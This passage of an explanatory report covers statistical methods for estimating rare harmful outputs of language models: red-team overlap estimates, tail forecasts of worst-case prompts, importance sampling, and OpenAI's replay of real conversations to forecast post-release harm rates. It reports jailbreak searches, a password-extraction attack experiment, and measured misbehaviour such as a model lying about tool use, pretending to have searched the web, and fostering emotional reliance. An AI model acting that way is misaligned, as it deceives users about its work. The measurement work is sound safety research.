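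The number of messages in a failed search can make it look more convincing than it is. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial, because the messages aren't independent. Repeating the trial means starting again with another person or a fresh automated run. The search also has to distinguish acceptable models from unsafe ones. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns raise the odds that a model is acceptable by a factor of about 7.6. With the 90% and 10% rates in Kaur's earlier example, one failed campaign raises them by a factor of nine.

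### Reporting the effort

A developer might report that red teaming found no critical failures after an afternoon of testing or after a year. Readers can judge the claim better if the developer also reports the number of testers, their expertise and access, the hours or computing time they used, and how many distinct failures they found and when. A team that finds ten failures in its first 100 hours and one in the next 100 may be running out of failures that it knows how to find. If it finds nine in the second 100 hours and then stops, it has probably stopped too soon.

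Effort per finding can also show progress between models. AISI reported that the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Such a ratio is imprecise if it comes from one search per model. If the models were equally resistant and each search had a constant chance of success per hour, the search on the newer model would still take at least 40 times as long as the other in about 2.4% of comparisons. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain AISI's result, but the true improvement could be much smaller or larger than 40-fold.

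Estimates of how many hours it takes to find a jailbreak also go out of date. A jailbreak that took an expert a working day in 2025 might take an automated attacker minutes in 2026, and once someone publishes it, anyone can copy it.

### Estimating what two teams missed

If two teams search separately, the overlap between their findings gives some idea of how much both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

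Suppose team A finds 40 distinct failures, team B finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Team A found 12 of team B's 30, or 40%. If team A also found 40% of all the failures, then its 40 findings imply a total of 100:

N = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 distinct failures, so about 42 remain. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives

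N = (41 × 31) / 13 − 1 ≈ 97,

with a 95% range of roughly 65 to 129. Even if every assumption holds, the teams may have missed as few as 7 failures or as many as 71.

The most doubtful assumption is that a failure on team A's list is no more likely than any other to be on team B's. Some failures are easier to find, and both teams will tend to find those. The table divides 200 failures into easy and hard ones and shows how many each team would find on average.

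| | Failures | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 24 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Hard | 160 | 16 | 12 | 1.2 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The teams' totals are the same as before, and the formula still gives 100, but the model has 200 failures. The estimate would also be too low if the teams shared training, lists of published attacks or an attacking model. It also leaves out failures that neither team could find, such as those that occur only in a language nobody on either team speaks.

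Dependence can also push the estimate up. If the organisers assign medical advice to one team and privacy to the other, the teams' lists will hardly overlap. With three shared failures instead of 12, the formula gives 400. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of computer-checked mathematics, describes the same problem with two ways of finding citations. Writers who use one form of citation tend not to use the other.

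The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same failure. If they count all wrong drug doses as one failure, the overlap between their lists will probably be larger than if they count each drug separately. They can reduce this problem by agreeing on categories before they compare lists.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, where the true total was known. Two of the logs passed through relays that the experiment shut down at the same time, so they tended to miss the same actions. With those two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true total in 10 of 277 runs (Theodoro excluded another 23 because of technical problems). When Theodoro added a record of the system's final state, which didn't depend on the relays, the interval contained the true total in 269 of the 277. In separate simulations,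 a modest dependence between missing records and the type of action reduced the share of intervals containing the true total to 19%, but their width hardly changed. A red team wouldn't know the true total, so it wouldn't see the error.

Red teaming benefits from teams that search in very different ways, such as doctors, security specialists and an automated attacker. With lists of failures from three or more teams, statisticians can also model some of the dependence between pairs of lists, although they still have to assume something about the failures that no team found.

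### Unseen-species estimates

A single team can estimate how much it has missed from how often its findings repeat. *STADS* (2018) applied this idea from ecology to software testing by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. If f₁ kinds appear exactly once in n observations, the Good–Turing method estimates a chance of f₁/n that the next observation will be a new kind.

Say a red team has logged 200 harmful replies, including 20 kinds of failure that it saw once and 10 that it saw twice. The chance that its next harmful reply will be a new kind is about 20/200, or 10%. Chao's estimator, also from ecology, uses the same counts to estimate a minimum number of unseen kinds:

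f₁² / (2f₂) = 20² / (2 × 10) = 20.

These formulas assume that the team keeps sampling in the same way, but a red team changes its method as it learns. An attacker that repeats one successful trick can log 1,000 harmful replies in which only two kinds of failure appear exactly once. The formula then gives a 0.2% chance that the next harmful reply will be of a new kind. That estimate is low because the attacker has stopped exploring, and a fresh team might find a new kind of failure on its first day.

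The estimates are more useful for deciding when a particular search has reached diminishing returns. Like capture-recapture, they cannot be used to predict how often users will encounter the remaining failures, since a missed failure may affect anywhere from one user a year to thousands a day.

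## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

When a harm is too rare to appear in a test, researchers can still learn something about its rate by estimating how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful reply.

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that the model produces a given harmful behaviour when it answers that prompt once. Two questions about a child's medicine may both get safe answers in a test, even though the elicitation probability is one in 50 for the first and one in a billion for the second. The rate of the harm is the average elicitation probability, with each prompt weighted by how often users send it.

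### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The direct way to estimate an elicitation probability is to send the prompt many times and count the harmful replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and no jailbreaks. For each request, they generated one greedy reply from each of five open models, always choosing the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 replies at random from each model. An AI grader scored every reply.

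| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B refuses nearly every request under greedy decoding, yet it answered almost three quarters of them harmfully at least once when sampled repeatedly. Using too few samples can also rank two models in the wrong order. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B after a few samples, but to more requests after 1,000 samples of each.

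Counting requests with at least one harmful reply magnifies the effect of the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm in 10,000 replies. The grader here was probably more accurate, because Olmo's 17.9% implies a false-alarm rate of at most about 2 per 100,000 if that rate was the same for every request and model. But some models may write replies that confuse a grader more often, so false alarms could explain part of the gap between models.

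Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. The experiment used 3.13 million replies per model. By the rule of three, a request that produced no harmful replies could still have an elicitation probability as high as 3 in 10,000.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

However many replies testers sample, they learn only about the prompts in the test. In 2025, Anthropic proposed a way to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. It assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the later ones, and it has five steps:

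1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of the m test prompts.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), where ln is the natural logarithm. A higher p gives a higher score.
3. Rank the scores, and give the i-th highest the frequency i/m, which is the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of the frequency on the vertical axis.
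5. Extend the line to a frequency of one in n, read off the score there and convert it back to a probability.

Let S be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The fitted line is

ln S = aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. For the score that one prompt in n exceeds, S = 1/n, so −ln n = aψ + b, and

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Since −ln p = e^(−ψ), this means that

−ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

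This is a power law. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is less than one because a is negative.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest p is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. The tenth highest also stands for the worst prompt in a typical 100. Between 100 and 1,000 prompts, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third for every tenfold increase, the forecast is:

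| Number of prompts | −ln p | Score ψ | p of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 100%. With a straight line through ln p instead, p would rise a hundredfold at each step, reaching 100% at 100,000 prompts and exceeding it beyond that.

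The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the highest p in the test had been 3 in 100,000 instead of 10 in 100,000, a line through the same two points would give 0.3% for the worst prompt in 100,000, not 1.7%. Fitting the line to ten points makes it steadier, but Anthropic acknowledges that the forecasts are sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and other maxima, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, ln S becomes nearly straight at the high end. Anthropic argues for this pattern partly by analogy with training, in which a model's errors shrink as a power of the computing used. Looking through more prompts for the worst one is, like training, a kind of search, so risk might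 grow in a similar way. The analogy is loose, and a better argument for using the line is how accurately it predicts.

### From the worst prompt to the rate

The worst prompt's elicitation probability tells a developer whether some user is likely to find a wording that works reliably. Anthropic also forecasts the share of prompts whose p exceeds a chosen threshold, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each of n prompts once:

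aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is very likely to produce a harmful reply. If the line in the example held for all prompts, the average p would be about 1.3 in a million. The chance of at least one harmful reply to 100,000 different prompts would be about 12%, although the forecast p for the worst of those prompts is only 1.7%. If the prompts were typical of what users send, 2.6 billion replies a day would include about 3,500 harmful ones.

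In the same example, prompts riskier than the worst in 1,000 account for about 92% of that average. A tester who averaged p over the 1,000 test prompts would typically get an estimate about eight times too low. Extrapolation is meant to supply the missing part, so an error in the line causes an error in the estimated rate.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Anthropic tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used up to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions.

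For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so the many ordinary prompts determine the forecast for the worst ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| p of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
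| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but many of the true probabilities were so small that an error of that size made no practical difference. The forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the others must have been off by more than two orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal method hardly improved.

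Underestimates matter most for safety because they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready. The line's forecast for the worst prompt was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, whose underestimates also tended to be larger. Averaging forecasts from many test sets roughly halved the line's error in predicting the share of prompts above a threshold.

Most of these results use a proxy for harm: the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing a dangerous detail, or the key word in that sentence. The researchers calculated this from token probabilities, without sampling, as in the memorisation tests. But a model can word the same dangerous instructions in many other ways, which the proxy doesn't count. The proxy works much better for a leaked phone number, because the digits are always the same, though the words before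 them can vary.

A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring how often a model gives harmful replies. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt and counted those that contained the key word. The average error for the worst prompt was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 for assuming that later prompts would be no worse than the worst in the test. The forecasts extended to at most 10,000 prompts, and a key word is still an imperfect sign of harm, because a refusal that names the ingredient would count as harmful.

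The forecasts can also help red teams allocate their budgets. Anthropic used them to predict whether a cheap attacking model or an expensive one would find the more dangerous prompt for the same money. The predictions were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the attacker that won more often. Accuracy was 79% when the two attackers' results differed more than a hundredfold.

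### Why the line errs

Schwarzer and Niekum analysed the method's errors mathematically and found that it tends to forecast too high. Chance variation in the ten highest scores flattens the fitted line, so the predicted score rises too fast as the line extends to rarer prompts. The overshoot grows as the forecast extends to more prompts. At 100 times the size of the test, it averages 2.1 times the rise in the true score when the number of prompts grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

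In the worked example, the average overshoot is 0.37 points of score. If the true figure for one prompt in 100,000 were 1.7%, a forecast with that overshoot would be 5.9%. The worst prompt in an actual batch of n exceeds the one-in-n threshold about 63% of the time, so a method that always hit the threshold exactly would usually be too low. The overshoot helps explain why Anthropic's forecasts were too low only a third of the time.

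The true relationship may also be curved. The forecast will be too high if very high scores are rarer than a straight line implies, and too low if they are more common. Schwarzer and Niekum examined several measures, including the toxicity and length of replies, in a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations. The shape of the relationship differed greatly between measures and sample sizes, so a developer can't assume that a line that works for one harm will work for another.

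The most dangerous error occurs when the test misses a whole cluster of risky prompts. Suppose one health question in 20,000 concerns a drug whose dose the model nearly always gets wrong. If ε is the cluster's share of all prompts, the chance that a test of m prompts misses it while a later set of n prompts contains it is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

With 1,000 test prompts and 100,000 later ones, this is about 94%. The line might give 1.7% for the worst prompt, while about five users in the later set ask about the drug and nearly all get a dangerous answer. Adjusting the line cannot correct this, because the ten highest scores contain no information about the missing cluster. Testers would need about 60,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one from that cluster.

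Schwarzer and Niekum reproduced the problem by giving a small model a password to keep secret. Most of their prompts were moderately good attacks, and a few were much stronger. In one illustration, the line predicted a 35% chance that the worst prompt would make the model reveal the password, but the actual chance was 93%.

They also retrained models to bring the scores closer to a line, without letting the training raise any prompt's risk. This reduced the squared error for the worst prompt about 60-fold in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only 1.4-fold in three runs on a model with 8 billion, whose forecasts were better to begin with. The training prompts included the same kind of strong attacks as the later ones, so it isn't clear that retraining would help with a cluster nobody knew about.

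### Drawing replies from a less safe variant

All these forecasts need an elicitation probability for each test prompt, and most are too small to count directly. Angell and colleagues estimate them with importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. They draw replies from a less safe variant of the model, which gives harmful answers often, and then weight each harmful reply by how likely the real model was to write it. For k replies x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

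p ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P_real(xᵢ) / P_variant(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a safe one. The two P's are the probabilities that the models give to the whole reply.

Suppose a parent asks about a dose and only three replies are possible:

| Reply | Real model | Less safe variant | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 draws from the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dose | 99.98% | 50% | not needed | 500 |
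| Double dose | 0.015% | 30% | 0.0005 | 300 |
| Tenfold dose | 0.005% | 20% | 0.00025 | 200 |

The estimate is (300 × 0.0005 + 200 × 0.00025)/1,000 = 0.0002, which equals the real model's total chance of giving a dangerous dose. A tester who drew 1,000 replies from the real model would see no dangerous dose 82% of the time.

The technique works well only if the variant often makes the same mistakes as the real model. Suppose the variant gave the tenfold dose just once in 10,000 replies, so that this answer had a weight of 0.5. About nine tests in ten would not include the answer, and their estimates would leave out a quarter of the true risk. In a test that included it once, it would add 0.0005 to the estimate, ten times its true share. The estimate would still be right on average over many tests, but a developer who ran only one could get a misleading result.

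Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 weighted replies with direct counts from 10,000 ordinary ones and found that most agreed. Across their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling for the same accuracy, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, which they tested with 20 leading but harmless questions for each.

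The direct counts are a rough standard, though. A request that produced ten harmful replies in 10,000 could have a true probability anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. At a true probability of one in 10,000, the direct count would be zero 37% of the time. The comparison left out requests with a count of zero, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

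The method also requires access to the model's weights. A developer has that for its own models, but an outside tester of ChatGPT or Claude normally doesn't.

### Extrapolating from blended models

A newer method, also from 2026, blends the real model's scores for the possible next tokens with those of its less safe variant before drawing each token. Testers start with blends weighted toward the less safe variant, where harmful replies are common, and measure how the share of harmful replies falls as they mix in more of the real model. They then extrapolate to estimate the rate for the real model alone.

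In trials on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, once the harmful share was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as the proportion of the real model in the blend rose. Suppose a blend with 50% of the real model complies with a harmful request 30% of the time, and a blend with 70% complies 3% of the time. The harmful share has fallen tenfold over 20 percentage points, so at 100% it should be about 0.1%.

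The researchers took requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and tried to identify those it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Blending matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling. This tests how well a method ranks requests, and a method can rank them correctly while estimating all their probabilities too high or too low.

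With small samples, a few responses can change the forecast a lot. If the 70% blend had complied once in 100 attempts instead of three times, the forecast in the example would have dropped from 0.1% to 0.006%. Measuring more blends reduces this problem. However, nobody has shown why the line should be straight, and it may bend for other models or harms. The method could also miss harms that the variant doesn't share. If the variant mostly overstates doses while the real model's rare mistake is to recommend a dangerous combination of drugs, blending in more of the variant will make overstated doses more common and reveal little about the combinations.

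### The effect of rewording

Even an accurate elicitation probability applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or trying to trick the model being tested. Rewording often changed the estimates by several orders of magnitude. For a request about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

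The worst of 25 estimates is likely to be an overestimate, so the researchers checked with fresh replies. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 replies to the original wording and 100 to the worst rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, so most of the effect was real. A developer who measures only one phrasing of a question about overdoses, even precisely, has learned little about how the model will respond to the thousands of people who ask it in their own words.

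Testers can treat wording as another source of chance and sample from it. If F is the share of sampled prompts with an elicitation probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is

1 − Fⁿ.

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded prompts and predicted the results for the remaining 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first and most requests probably had wordings in both. This method also can't forecast a probability higher than any in the sample, so the fitted line is used for that.

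### Estimates from inside the model

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton posed a simpler problem, which they call low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model that always picks its most probable next token will pick one particular token when given random inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the benchmark's models as having only one, two or four layers, so Wu and Hilton could run them on about 4 billion random inputs and count how often each target token came up. The target probabilities lie between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

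Wu and Hilton tried importance sampling over inputs, which often fails to find any input that produces the rarest tokens and then gives an estimate of zero. Their second method uses activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next token. It splits each activation into two parts and combines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. It treats the parts as independent, which they may not be, and its estimates for the rarest tokens tend to be too high.

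Parulekar and Liu also work with activations but approach the rare event in stages. They start with a large set of simulated activations and keep those that come closest to producing the target token. They copy these, vary the copies slightly and repeat the selection with a stricter cutoff. They then multiply the fractions kept at each stage to get the estimate. If they keep a tenth at each of eight stages, the estimate is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million.

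The staged method's estimates were closer to the true values on average than those from recombined activations, but more scattered from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer might prefer the staged method for estimating the risk of a leak that would merely annoy someone, but a method that usually overestimates may be better when the risk is advice that could kill.

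These tests differed greatly from a chatbot giving dangerous answers, because the inputs were strings of random tokens and the event was a single output token. An activation that the sampler finds may not correspond to any text a user could type. The benchmark's probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token appeared only about four times in the count.

Dorman and colleagues estimate probabilities for whole replies without using a less safe variant. Their software cuts a reply at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours the rare property. It repeats this many times, varying how strongly the rule favours that property, then corrects for the bias this introduces. The method could in principle apply to harmful advice, but it needs a very large number of generated replies, which is one reason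 they tried it on a model with only about 8 million parameters.

### Carrying a forecast over to public use

Anthropic's forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude more prompts than the test. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to the 2.6 billion that ChatGPT received daily in 2025 spans more than six orders of magnitude. Extending the line in the worked example that far gives about a 50% chance that the day's worst prompt would produce a harmful reply. Anthropic expects the method to work at such scales, but checking this would require generating and scoring millions or billions of prompts.

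The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. In the misuse experiments this was true by design, because the same AI model wrote both the test prompts and the later ones, following the same instructions. In public use, attackers adapt and new features bring new kinds of requests. Anthropic suggests drawing test prompts from past usage or a small trial release, which would help more with ordinary users than with attackers.

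Rates are even harder to estimate for long conversations. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. They propose extending importance sampling to conversations by adding a simulated user and multiplying the weights from all the model's turns. After 20 turns, a few conversations could have almost all the weight, so the method might need far more samples than for a single reply.

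## Replaying real conversations with the new model

OpenAI tests models with deployment simulation, a method it described in June 2026. The company replays the openings of past user conversations with its chatbot and has the candidate model write the next reply. Because the openings are a random sample of production traffic, the share of harmful replies can serve directly as a forecast of the rate after release, unlike a score on hard prompts.

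### The five steps

Williams and colleagues divide the method into five steps:

1. Sample conversation openings. The developer picks user messages at random from recent traffic, keeps each conversation up to and including that message, and deletes everything after it.
2. Generate the next reply. The candidate model answers each opening under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
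3. Audit the replies. An automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet.
4. Freeze the estimates. The developer adds any new kind of failure to its list, fixes the instructions for each grader and records the share of replies that each one flags. These shares are the forecasts.
5. Check the forecasts after release. The same graders score real conversations with the new model.

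Suppose a parent describes a feverish child over three messages and then asks how much medicine to give. The candidate model receives the whole exchange, including the old model's earlier replies, and writes its own answer to the last question. The parent never sees that answer, so a wrong dose in it would not harm anyone.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on the Thinking models in the GPT-5 series, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used graders running on GPT-5 Thinking to detect 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The researchers registered their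 forecasts for GPT-5.4 and reconstructed those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards.

### How often ChatGPT gave harmful replies

The check after release also produced measured harm rates for a chatbot in public use, which outsiders rarely see. The table gives flagged replies per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
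| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Help with violent crime | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |

Unsafe help with self-harm became less common with each new model, but GPT-5.4 produced flagged hate content more than three times as often as GPT-5.

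If GPT-5.4's self-harm rate applied to all of the 2.6 billion replies that ChatGPT gave daily in mid-2025, it would amount to about 96,000 replies a day. This figure is only illustrative, because the sample covered one family of models and left out business accounts, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. Grader mistakes also matter at such low rates, since one false alarm per 100,000 turns would account for more than a quarter of GPT-5.4's self-harm flags.

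The rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use, and for a typical category that variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. OpenAI was updating system prompts during those weeks, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation came from users. A difference between two columns of the table may therefore have causes other than the model.

### Predicting whether a harm will rise or fall

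A developer deciding on a release may first want to know which harms will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with a set of hard prompts from real conversations that OpenAI already used for its system cards. The set predicted a rise in a harm if the new model failed on more of the prompts than the old one.

Hard prompts existed for nine of the categories, which gave 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Over all 27, including many small changes, replay was correct in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

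The gap between replay and the hard prompts is partly due to extremism. No model failed any of the hard prompts in that category, so they predicted no change at all three releases and were wrong each time. On the other ten large changes, replay was right nine times and the hard prompts seven. But the extremism result also shows a weakness of fixed prompt sets, because the failure rate in public use rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 while the score stayed perfect. Replay's one large error was predicting a fall in sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, when the real rate rose by two thirds.

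Replay predicts whether a harm's rate will rise or fall by comparing its estimates for both models, so some of the errors in those estimates cancel. For self-harm, it estimated 6.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 5.5 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate did fall, from 5.0 to 3.7. Both estimates were too high, so a developer who compared the estimate of 5.5 for GPT-5.4 with the known rate of 5.0 for GPT-5.2 would have expected a rise.

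### Forecasting the rate itself

Predicting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI reports that across the three releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and forecasts correlated strongly with outcomes. A strong correlation is easier to achieve when some categories are hundreds of times as common as others. A stricter test is whether replay predicts rates better than assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one.

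The next table compares the two for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000 turns. "Mental health" means reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and "emotional reliance" means encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. "Calculator hacking" was a new failure in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as though it had searched the web.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
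|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

In the first four rows, the old model's rate was closer to the new model's actual rate than the replay forecast was. Emotional reliance became two and a half times as common, which replay did not predict. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast. Replay was more accurate than the old rate for hate and much more accurate for lying about tools, where the old rate was less than a third of the actual rate.

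Chance can explain the forecast errors on self-harm and mental health, but not those on emotional reliance and calculator hacking. If the forecasts came from about 200,000 replayed openings, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, the self-harm forecast rested on roughly 11 flagged replies and the mental health forecast on roughly 6. At that sample size, the replay would have contained about 21 flagged replies for emotional reliance, compared with the 64 expected from the actual rate, and about 3 for calculator hacking, compared with an expected 70.

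Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat the old rates overall. They scored each forecast p against the K flagged replies found among N real ones:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better, and a forecast scores badly if it assigns a very low probability to something that then happens often. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the data did not support the hypothesis. A few categories largely determined the average. A loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled out the large gain on lying about tools. For fabricated facts, replay forecast a rate of 127 per 100,000, while GPT-5.2's rate had been 268 and GPT-5.4's turned out to be 322. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

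Replay was more useful where rates changed a lot. It predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

The researchers estimated rates from the hard prompts by fitting a curve for each category that related three earlier models' prompt scores to their real rates. Replay came closer to the actual rate than this method in 6 of the 9 categories. Three models are very few for such a fit, and it broke down when a model gave no disallowed answers. GPT-5.4 gave none to the hard prompts about non-violent crime, so the estimate was 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and replay had forecast 12.0. For self-harm, the hard prompts came closer than replay, with an estimate of 4.5.

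### Revisions and corrections

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. They then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in public use. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcome data until the next day.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the hard-prompt estimates, and correcting them made that baseline stronger. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse guide than they were. The table shows the results at each stage. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to replay if replay were no better than the alternative.

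| Forecasts | Better than the old rate | p | Better than hard prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, revised | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

A developer making the release decision would have had only the March forecasts, and those did not significantly beat either alternative. In the last row, the p-value for the hard prompts is just under the usual cutoff of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues caution against treating this result as a confirmed prediction because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They published the whole history, so readers can at least see how much the result depends on such choices.

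### Imperfect replay and changed conversations

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model differently. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running a second replay after the release. GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own real conversations, so only the testing conditions could differ from public use. The forecast error is then the product of two ratios:

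forecast / actual rate = (forecast / second replay) × (second replay / actual rate)

The first ratio measures the effect of different conversations, and the second measures the effect of imperfect replay. Suppose the forecast is 5 per 100,000, the second replay gives 10 and the actual rate is 20. Then each effect has halved the estimate. The two effects can also cancel out. If the forecast is 10, the second replay gives 5 and the actual rate is 10, the forecast matches the actual rate even though each effect changed the estimate by a factor of two.

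Most of the largest errors came from imperfect replay. If the replay had matched the product exactly, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from the software that serves real users, and they have since fixed this. The affected behaviours included calculator hacking, which depends on how the model uses its browser.

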